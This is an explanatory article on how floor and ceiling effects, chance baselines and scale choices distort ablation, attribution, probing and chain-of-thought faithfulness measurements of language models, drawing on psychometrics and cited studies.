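# Floor and ceiling effects in interpretability and faithfulness measurements

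## What is measured, and what floors and ceilings are

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that scores gather at the bottom of the scale, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that they gather at the top. In either case, real differences between people or real effects of a treatment may not show up in the scores. The terms come from psychological testing and statistics, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models face the same problem. They give a language model (a neural network trained to predict how a text continues) a set of questions, change something inside the model or in its written reasoning, and check whether the score changes. If the score had little room to move, an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the intervention had no effect.

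Psychologists usually detect floor and ceiling effects by counting how many people get extreme scores. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* follows a convention from earlier health research, under which an effect is present when more than 15% of respondents get the lowest or the highest possible score. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery*, a study of 100 healthy Danes, reports that 16 of the battery's 42 main outcomes had at least 10% of participants at one extreme. In a task where participants had to learn which option was best, the formula for a person's learning rate assumes that the person does better than guessing, and the researchers could not compute a rate for 32 of the 100 participants. Some methods for studying AI models have a similar weakness, because they assume a level of success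 that a weak model does not reach.

### Four kinds of measurement

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The last layer yields a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from what happens between the input text and the logits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews most of its methods.

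A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as a city's location from the activations at the city's name. A successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the property. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, the model may not use the information.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and measure what happens to the output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers might insert activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Ablation is the special case in which they delete the activation by setting it to zero or an average value.

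Attribution gives each input or internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. If a model classifies a film review as negative, an attribution method might give most of the credit to the word "dull". Many of these methods use gradients, which describe how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly.

The last kind of measurement concerns the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, the degree to which the reasoning it writes before its answer reflects what produced that answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses four common tests: cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with filler, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. To add a mistake, for example, a researcher might put an error into the third step of a calculation and see whether the final answer changes.

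### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Suppose a model scores 26% on a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. Researchers remove one of the model's components, run the test again, and accuracy does not fall. This result does not show that the model doesn't use the component, because accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

The 26% is realistic. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. A 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 26.0% on it.

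The floor is the lowest score that one can expect on a measure. It can mean the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing (25% with four equally likely options), or the score that a trivial method achieves, which can be much higher. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, which has four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options and a chance level of 10%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that accuracy on EgoSchema, a benchmark of questions about videos, was 27.6 points above chance when the model had no access to the video. A score of 38% on MMLU is therefore well above chance but slightly below what a model achieved without the question. That score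 alone does not show whether a model relied on shortcuts, since a model that sees the question may not need them.

Scores can fall below either kind of floor. A model that systematically prefers wrong options scores below chance, and explanations can do worse than chance too. *ICE* (2026) scores attributions by a win rate whose reference level is 50%. It tested 56 English configurations by deleting text, and 18 of them fell below that level.

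The ceiling is the highest attainable score, and it too has two senses. The first is the end of the scale, such as 100% accuracy. Recent models often score close to it on easy formats. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) had models write exam items and recorded how many passed a quality check. On multiple-choice items, the pass rates of four models ranged from 95.2% to 99.1%, a spread of 3.9 points. On fill-in-the-blank items, the spread was 13.9 points, over a partly different set of models.

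The second sense is the limit set by the available information. If the input does not determine the answer, no method can reach the end of the scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds both information-based boundaries into the reading of probe scores. His floor is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and his ceiling is what the full input can predict. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom, the range within which a measurement can show a difference. The share of it that a probe recovers is

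(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. When he changed the type of data, the networks still represented about the same share of the available information, although the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data held less information, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

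A capability regime is a range of performance on a task: near chance, intermediate or near perfect. The regime depends on the format of the questions as well as on the model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on the same questions in two formats. In one, the model chose a letter from a list of options. In the other, the model saw no list, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but above chance with answer texts. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts.

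### Three places where the room can run out

The floor or ceiling that spoils a comparison may be in the model's task score, as with the 26% above. This case is the easiest to notice because papers usually report task accuracy.

A floor or ceiling may also lie in the score of the measuring instrument. A model could answer 60% of questions correctly, well away from either limit, while probes on every one of its layers predict some property with 100% accuracy. Nobody could then tell from the probes which layer represents the property best. A faithfulness test that counts changed answers can also hit a floor, returning zero for two models that rely on their reasoning to quite different degrees.

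The third place is the baseline used for comparison. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up test of commonsense sentence completion, the options-only classifier of Chandak and colleagues scored 93%, so even a perfect model could beat it by only seven points. The same limit applies when researchers measure how much written reasoning helps a model that already answers nearly everything correctly without it.

### No change at 26%

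A true null result requires that the intervention have no effect large enough to matter and that the measurement could have detected such an effect. In the removed-component example, the second condition fails.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so an accuracy of 26% means k is about 1.3%. If the component carried all of this knowledge, removing it would lower accuracy to 25%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than this one point unless the damaged model starts to favour wrong answers, and on a test of 1,000 questions sampling error alone is larger than that. The researchers should therefore expect much the same result whether the component carries all of the knowledge or none of it. Removal might even change most of the model's answers with little effect on accuracy, since one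 set of guesses scores about as well as another.

A finer measure can detect an effect even when accuracy is already at zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The model got 0.0% of simple additions right, so its accuracy could not fall, but the probability it gave to the right answer could. For five heads that Huang had selected on a different task, his figures imply that removing one head lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.27 on average, which cuts the probability itself by about a quarter. This does not show that the heads are specialized for arithmetic, because Huang removed them by setting their output to zero, a value the model never met in training, and part of the drop may be general disruption.

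The weak models in the *OLMES* comparison had some knowledge of school science but could not express it by choosing a letter. A component that supplied this knowledge would appear unimportant in a lettered test, but might prove important if researchers scored the answer texts instead.

### No change at 99%

Now suppose the model scores 99%, and removing the component again leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy could have fallen 74 points before reaching chance, so the result shows that the model can answer these questions without the component. (If the change were meant to *improve* the model, accuracy could rise only one point from 99%, and far more from 26%.) But there are two reasons, both unrelated to chance accuracy, why the model may still use the component.

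Surplus confidence can hide the effect of removing a component when the measure is accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, and a strong model's first choice may lead by a wide margin. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences containing two names. In a typical sentence, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average logit difference, the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Removing a component that contributed a full point to that difference could still leave the right name ahead, at odds of about 13 to 1. Huang found similar effects on a word-copying task where the model scored 99.5%. Removing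 one of his five selected heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, and a drop of that size need not change the top-ranked word.

The other reason is compensation. Wang and colleagues identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that take over when the regular ones are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would underestimate the importance of both groups.

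Researchers disagree about how the compensation works. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. Within the normal range of activations, most of the downstream components they examined responded in proportion, with no sign that compensation switched on at some point. In their account, these components already counteract the signal before it is weakened, and do so less as it weakens. Either way, ablation can underestimate what the removed component did.

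Whether a model is at the ceiling also depends on the study. GPT-2 small got 79.7% on the same name task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The 99.3% figure counts only how often the right name was more probable than the wrong one. In the study that reported that figure, the right name's average probability was just 49%.

Controls help to distinguish a real absence of effect from a test that could not have detected one. A positive control is an intervention known to work. If researchers remove something that the model certainly needs and a score of 26% still does not fall, the test had no room to show an effect. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) ruled out two technical explanations for its null result but ran no positive control, and it acknowledges that the question remains open. A null control is an intervention or predictor that should show no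 real effect, and it locates the floor. Huang compared his five selected heads, which had an effect of 0.412, with 1,000 random draws of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029. He also checked that the intervention removed what it was supposed to remove. Existing code for deleting single heads acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, and the five heads it ranked as most important included none of the five from the corrected version.

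## Why scores near chance or near perfect carry little information

A score of 26% and a score of 99% both leave little to measure, though not to the same degree. A standard formula from educational testing puts numbers on the difference. It separates accuracy, which researchers observe, from ability, which they have to infer:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−t))

Here p is the probability of a right answer, c is the guessing rate, and t is the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the question. Psychometricians call this the three-parameter logistic model. (The third parameter describes how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers. The calculations below fix it at 1.)

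One can read 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) as the probability that the test-taker knows the answer, which is k in the earlier 26% example. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that the value of c that fits real tests is often below the chance level. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets c to the chance level, as do the examples below.

### How far accuracy moves, and how noisy it is

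On a test without guessing, c is 0, and a fall of 1 in t divides the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. This lowers accuracy by 23 points if the model starts at 50%, 7.5 points if it starts at 95%, and only 1.7 points if it starts at 99%. An intervention that reduced two models' ability equally could therefore look serious in one and negligible in the other.

Sampling error also varies along the scale. Fisher information accounts for both this error and the slope of p, which is how fast p changes with t. For a single question, it is the squared slope divided by p(1 − p), the variance of one right-or-wrong answer. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of an estimate of t is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table gives the results for 400 equally difficult questions with four options each.

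| | t = −3 | t = 0 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 28.6% | 62.5% | 96.4% |
| Loss of accuracy if t falls by 1 | 2.2 points | 17.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Standard error of accuracy | 2.3 points | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Fisher information per question | 0.006 | 0.150 | 0.033 |
| Standard error of t | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A score near 100% is only about half as precise a measure of ability as the score of 62.5%, even though its error bar on accuracy is the smallest of the three. The error bar is smaller by a factor of 2.6, but the slope is smaller by a factor of 5.5.

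Scores near the floor carry even less information than scores near the ceiling. The slope is the same at t = −3 and t = 3, so the whole difference in information between 0.006 and 0.033 comes from noise. At t = −3 the model can answer about 5% of the questions without guessing but gets 29% right, so roughly five in six of its right answers are lucky guesses. These guesses vary from one set of questions to the next and do not reflect ability. Near the ceiling there is much less guessing, and a wrong answer is clear evidence that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Estimating t as precisely as at t = 0 would take about 27 times as many questions at t = −3, and between four and five times as many at t = 3.

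The formula shows how this continues further out. With k for the probability of knowing the answer, the information simplifies to

k² × (1 − p) / p.

When ability is far below the difficulty of the questions, each unit of ability lost divides k by almost 2.7 and the information by about 7. When ability is far above the difficulty, each unit gained divides the information by only about 2.7. Without guessing, p equals k, so the information is k(1 − k) and falls equally fast toward the floor and the ceiling.

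This asymmetry assumes that a sufficiently able model never gets a question wrong, which may be false. If 3% of the questions have a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores about 97%, and some errors no longer reflect a lack of knowledge. The information at t = 3 then drops from 0.033 to 0.018. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, fitted a version of the formula with such an upper limit to the answers of 12 language models on 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. The share of questions that carried almost no information (less than 0.0001) was 70% at the ability of the weakest model, 44% at the median ability, and 88% at the ability of the strongest model.

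These benchmarks were thus worse at the ceiling than at the floor, presumably because they had many more easy questions than very hard ones. The exact shares are not robust, however. They fell to 9% for the weakest model and 6.5% for the strongest when Mandujano Reyes allowed for uncertainty about each question's difficulty. In his analysis, only two of the 66 possible pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95% probability.

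Questions give the most information when they are about as difficult as the model can manage. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) puts this peak at 50% accuracy when there is no guessing. With four answer options, the formula puts it at about 68%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also found that the most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, were those whose difficulty was close to the model's ability.

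### Which model lost more?

Suppose that researchers remove the same component from two models. The weak model falls from 60% to 50%, and the strong one from 97% to 95%. It seems obvious that the component matters more to the weak model, which lost ten points against two. But the logit of accuracy, log(p/(1 − p)), falls by 0.41 in the weak model and by 0.53 in the strong one. Other reasonable scales disagree as well:

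| Scale | Weak model | Strong model | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 2 | Weak |
| Logit of accuracy | 0.41 | 0.53 | Strong |
| Probit of accuracy | 0.25 | 0.24 | Weak, barely |
| Ability t, with c = 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Weak, barely |
| Increase in number of errors | 25% | 67% | Strong |

The probit replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and few datasets could show which is right, but they give different answers here. Adjusting the logit for guessing also changes the answer.

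An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor (here, the ablation) depends on another (here, the model). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why many interactions depend on the measurement scale. He imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Researchers observe the probability of recall but care about the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how one maps onto the other. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. Under two of them, information also decayed faster in the condition where recall fell faster. Under the third it decayed equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth it decayed faster in the other condition.

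Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, treat floor and ceiling effects as one form of a more general problem. Whenever the relation between the observed and the underlying quantity is curved, equal steps in one are unequal steps in the other. In their example, which involves no values near a floor or ceiling, going from 40 to 50 km/h on a 100 km trip saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes the same problem in genetics, where rescaling a trait can create an apparent interaction between genes and environment.

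An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. The ablation example is removable because both models get worse and the strong one stays ahead. A crossover is not removable. If the ablation made the weak model worse and the strong one better, the effects would have opposite signs on every scale. The interaction would also remain on every scale if the strong model fell from 97% to 40%, below the weak model's 50%, because its drop would include the weak model's entire drop and more.

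An intermediate case matters a great deal for interpretability. Suppose that an ablation lowers the strong model from 90% to 70% and leaves the weak one at 26%. Taken literally, this interaction is not removable either, because no rescaling can turn a change of zero into a loss. But the weak model's zero change is only an estimate, and the test could hardly detect a loss so close to chance. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" and warn against relying on a condition at chance or at ceiling to establish one.

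Researchers often overlook the issue. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. They also surveyed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on the claim. Percentage points suit claims about consequences, such as how many more users will get a wrong answer. In the example, the weak model gives 100 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions and the strong one gives 20 more. Transforming the scores doesn't change these counts. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept interactions stated in terms of the observed scores but object to extending the conclusion to an underlying process.

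A claim that one model *relies* more on a component is about an underlying process, so it requires an assumption about how reliance translates into accuracy. Researchers often use logits because they have no floor or ceiling and because equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. Neither property shows that the mechanism works in logits. Wagenmakers and colleagues make this point about the logit, and they doubt that a single proper scale exists, since the same process can be described at several levels.

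Measuring accuracy in logits can look like a more natural choice than it is, because "logit" has two meanings. A language model's raw scores for tokens are also called logits, and its components contribute to them more or less additively. But the logit of an *accuracy* is a different quantity. If an ablation reduces the right answer's lead in raw score by one unit on every question, accuracy falls by the share of questions on which the lead was smaller than one unit, which depends on how the leads are distributed. Two models could therefore have the same reduction in raw-score lead but different drops in accuracy, whether measured in percentage points, logits or probits.

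When the scale is uncertain, it is reasonable to repeat the analysis on several plausible ones, as Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest. A conclusion that holds on all of them is more credible. In the ablation example, the conclusion changes with the scale. With 400 separate questions in each condition, the weak model lost 8 percentage points more than the strong model, with a standard error of about 3.8, which is fair evidence of a larger loss. On the logit scale, the strong model lost 0.12 more, but the standard error is about 0.40, so there is almost no evidence that its loss was larger.

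### Ratios with small denominators

Another way to compare models with different amounts of headroom is to divide each model's gain by its headroom, as Garg did with probe scores. A model that improves from 60% to 80% gains 20 of the 40 points available, and one that improves from 95% to 97.5% gains 2.5 of 5. Both gain half of their headroom, but the second result is far less certain.

Suppose that researchers test a model on 400 items in each of two conditions and that the true difference between the conditions is small. The standard error of the gain, as a share of headroom, is then approximately

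√(2p / (n(1 − p))),

where p is the baseline accuracy and n is the number of items per condition. It is about 0.09 at a baseline of 60% and 0.31 at 95%. At 99% it reaches 0.70. At a baseline of 95%, a 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.6 in both directions, and an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with no gain at all and with a perfect score. The error of the raw difference does shrink as the baseline rises, from 3.5 points at 60% to 1.5 at 95%. But the headroom shrinks much faster, from 40 points to 5.

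This calculation treats the two conditions as independent samples and the headroom as known. If both conditions use the same items, the answers usually correlate, and the sampling error is smaller. The headroom is also an estimate. A model with a true accuracy of 95% makes 20 errors in 400 answers on average, but it could easily make 15 or 25. A gain of eight right answers is 53% of the headroom if the model made 15 errors and 32% if it made 25.

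Physics education researchers have used such a ratio, called normalized gain, since the 1990s. It is the rise in a class's average score divided by the largest possible rise. Its inventor, Richard Hake, wanted to compare courses whose students started with different knowledge, and he reported that the ratio did not correlate with pretest scores. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, tested this on 4,551 students from 89 courses and concluded that normalized gain favours groups with high pretest scores. They also cite a study in which men appeared to learn more than women when measured by normalized gain, but not by any other measure, including course grades and exams.

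Normalized gain behaves worse for individuals than for groups. A student with a perfect pretest who then loses a point has a normalized gain of minus infinity. When researchers average individual ratios, those with the smallest denominators can dominate the result, so dividing the average gain by the average headroom is usually safer. Nissen and colleagues compare normalized gain with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores instead of the headroom. This only partly avoids the problem, because a ceiling also compresses the standard deviation.

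### Weak correlations in a narrow range

Many studies test whether two measures correlate across models, for example whether more accurate models also give more faithful explanations. The correlation depends on how much the models in the sample differ. If they all score between 95% and 99%, the correlation will usually be weaker than in a sample that runs from 40% to 99%, even if the underlying relation is the same.

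If the relation is linear with constant scatter, and the sample keeps only a fraction u of the original standard deviation of one measure, a correlation of r becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.70 and u = 0.4, the formula gives a correlation of 0.37. The regression slope stays the same on average, so it is often better than the correlation for comparing two samples. The formula also applies to samples that deliberately combine very weak and very strong models. These have a u above 1 and will show a higher correlation than a typical group of models.

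The limits of the scale cause a second loss of information by compressing real differences. In the formal account of a ceiling effect in *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019), the same improvement raises the expected score less and less as it approaches the maximum, and the variance of the scores shrinks towards zero. When real differences are small, sampling error makes up more of the remaining variation. Suppose the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of one point around 97%, and each model answers 400 questions. The sampling error is then 0.85 points, and a true correlation of 0.70 with some other measure would appear as about 0.53. If the true accuracies instead had a standard deviation of ten points around 60%, the same correlation would appear as 0.68.

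Researchers can also narrow the range themselves by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly, or only the items on which an intervention had a large measured effect. Filtering this way also adds selection bias.

### Interactions that a ceiling creates

If a better prompt raises t by 1 in every model, on a test without guessing, a model at t = 0 improves from 50% to 73%, while a model at t = 3 improves from 95% to 98%. A researcher who analyses accuracy will find that the prompt helps weak models more, although it raised every model's ability equally. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) explains that, in general, an interaction of this type may be real or may result from two additive effects and a curved scale.

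Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, measured how often a hard ceiling produces such false findings. They simulated an outcome that depended on two correlated variables with no interaction between them, then capped the outcome and one of the variables at the same value. With 100 cases and 10% of the capped variable's scores at the ceiling, ordinary regression produced a significant interaction in 69.8% of the simulations, compared with an intended rate of 5%. With 20% at the ceiling, it did so in 80.3%.

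The outcome had a wider spread than the capped variable, so more of its values were at the ceiling. The simulation's settings imply that about 25% were there in the milder condition, which makes the result somewhat less surprising. Cases that were high on both variables should have had the highest outcomes, but the cap lowered them, so each variable seemed to matter less when the other was high. More data made the problem worse, because regression estimates the distorted relation more precisely from a larger sample. With 500 cases, ordinary regression found the nonexistent interaction every time.

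Ceiling effects can also make a simple comparison of two conditions show a difference that doesn't exist. Wang and Li simulated 100 pairs of scores with equal true means, where the second set of scores was 1.5 times as spread out as the first. A paired t-test falsely found a difference 18.2% of the time when 10% of the first set was at the ceiling, and 46% of the time when 30% was. When the two sets were equally spread out, the distortions cancelled out and the false positive rate stayed near 5%.

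Šimkovic and Träuble tested a wider range of methods and ceiling shapes. Bias and uncertainty usually grew together as the ceiling became stronger, but in some cases the results became more biased and more certain at once. This also affected equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that a difference is too small to matter. A significant equivalence test near a ceiling therefore does not by itself establish that an intervention had no effect.

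### What Tobit models can repair

A Tobit model treats a score at the limit of a scale as incomplete information. If the scale ends at 10, a recorded 10 means "10 or more". The model assumes an underlying score that has no limits and follows a normal distribution around its predicted value. Each score inside the limits contributes its probability density to the likelihood, while each score at a limit contributes the probability that the underlying score lies at or beyond that limit. The fitted parameters are those that make the observed scores most likely.

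Wang and Li applied their version to a memory test in which 96 young adults recalled lists of 12 words. 33% of them got the maximum score on the first occasion and 42% on the second. The ordinary estimate of the improvement was 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The Tobit estimate was 0.38 words (p = 0.045). In the simulations with false interactions, the Tobit models cut the error rate for 100 cases from 70–80% to 5–7%.

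The simulations favoured the method because their underlying scores came from the normal distribution that it assumes. When the assumptions are wrong, Tobit estimates can stay biased however large the sample is, and *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) recommends testing them before drawing conclusions. According to the documentation of the statistical software package *QuantileMix* (2026), a successful fit does not confirm the assumptions, and a Tobit effect is a change in the average *underlying* score. The 0.38 words above are therefore an estimate of what people would have gained on a test without a maximum, not of what they gained on the test they took. The calculation can also fail to converge, as it did when Wang and Li tried to estimate an interaction in the same memory data by maximum likelihood, although a Bayesian version converged.

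A dispute in psychology shows how a Tobit model can help test the claim that a ceiling hid an effect. As Šimkovic and Träuble recount, a 2008 study found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and the original researcher blamed a ceiling effect, because many participants in both groups had given the most extreme rating. When other researchers reanalysed the data, a Tobit model still showed no significant effect, and a simulation suggested that the replication had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The ceiling was probably not severe enough to explain the null result.

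For language models, the method suits scores that researchers or their instruments have cut off, such as a quality rating that stops at 10, but it suits accuracy less well. A model's accuracy on a long test approaches 100% gradually and rarely reaches it exactly, so there are few scores at the limit that the Tobit model could treat as cut off. Šimkovic and Träuble distinguish such soft ceilings from the hard ceilings that the Tobit model assumes, and found that a suitable transformation, such as the logit, often worked well for soft ceilings. The logistic formula with guessing is another natural choice for right-or-wrong answers.

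A Tobit model does not fix a floor at chance either, because it is designed for scores that are cut off at a limit. A score of 25% on a four-option test can be an average of lucky and unlucky guesses, and it can come out at 22% or 28% without any change in ability. Such answers contain very little information about ability, so no method of analysis can recover much about it from them. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found that simple Tobit models did not repair analyses of change scores. It recommends using an instrument without floors or ceilings where possible, on the grounds that "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

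## Probes: how much of a score the input text already explains

A probe can score well on a property that the model never computed. With enough training examples, the probe may learn the task by itself, and sometimes the input text reveals the answer. In both cases the floor is far above chance, so the score alone is poor evidence about the model. Researchers have built several controls, and each measures a different floor.

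### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then built a null control, called a control task, by giving each distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

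| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored within 0.1 points of each other on real tags, near the top of the scale, but differed by more than 20 points on random tags. In a harder task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, one network scored higher on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

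A control task therefore measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising words, but not how much of the real score came from memorising, because a probe that can memorise may not need to. Pimentel and colleagues criticise the design itself in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In the control task, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's activations contain no information about the random labels. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5% of the random tags right and would have ranked as the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite.

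A second null control trains the same probe on a copy of the model whose weights are still at their random starting values. The probe's score measures what the architecture, the input features and the probe can achieve together, without anything the model learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this control in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The untrained network scored only 3 points below the best trained one on part-of-speech tags, and 8 points below on a set of 1,327 finer grammatical labels.

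These small gaps depended on how much data the probe had. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on 1% of the sentences, the untrained network fell below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the trained networks lost much less. They argue that a probe with plenty of data can memorise combinations of neighbouring words, and they found that the untrained network's activations revealed those words better than any trained network's did. Using less probe data can therefore widen the gap between trained and untrained networks, because the untrained network's score falls further. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) builds a similar idea into the score by counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that has to memorise a lot then gets a worse score even if its accuracy is high.

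For whole sentences, the floor can be even closer to the score. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined pre-trained word vectors using random, untrained encoders and compared the results with two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, although SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. Most of the performance evidently came from the word vectors.

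In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network that designs drug molecules predicted how drug-like a molecule is with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes could not detect what it had learned.

Combining the two controls can change a conclusion. A linear probe for part-of-speech tags had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer adds almost nothing, since the probe scored 96.6% on it and 96.3% on the untrained encoder.

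Researchers can also design a control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved this shortcut but removed any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes beat the control's AUROC by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

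### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can be misleading. Suppose a layer contains only the part-of-speech information that the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative, even though the layer contains information that the word vectors lack.

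Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together:

conditional gain = score(baseline and layer) − score(baseline).

Subtracting the word vectors' score from each ELMo layer's score gave a gain of 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the word vectors instead gave gains of 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the second layer dropped information that was already available from the word vectors.

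These bits measure *usable* information, which is the information a particular type of probe can extract. In the stricter mathematical sense, a text and its encrypted version contain the same information about the topic, and a model's activations can never contain more information than its input did. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing should not measure information in this strict sense. Garg uses the limit on what activations can contain as a ceiling.

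### Floor and ceiling as formulas

Garg starts from a target T, the quantity that the probe predicts. The researcher declares some restricted information O, consisting of simple inputs that already say something about T. The full information I is everything the model received, so it contains O and some additional evidence X. The floor, the ceiling and U, the share of the headroom that the probe recovers, are then

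floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E is the average over examples. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible prediction of T from O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible prediction of T from the whole input. A probe that scores below the floor gives no evidence that the model extracted anything beyond O.

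In the experiment mentioned earlier, small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) combine 32 simulated studies into one estimate for each example. The network receives each study's estimate and sampling variance σ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network is not given. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the network has to estimate τ² from the spread of the studies' estimates. The target T is the logarithm of the sum of these weights, O is the set of sampling variances, and X is the set of estimates.

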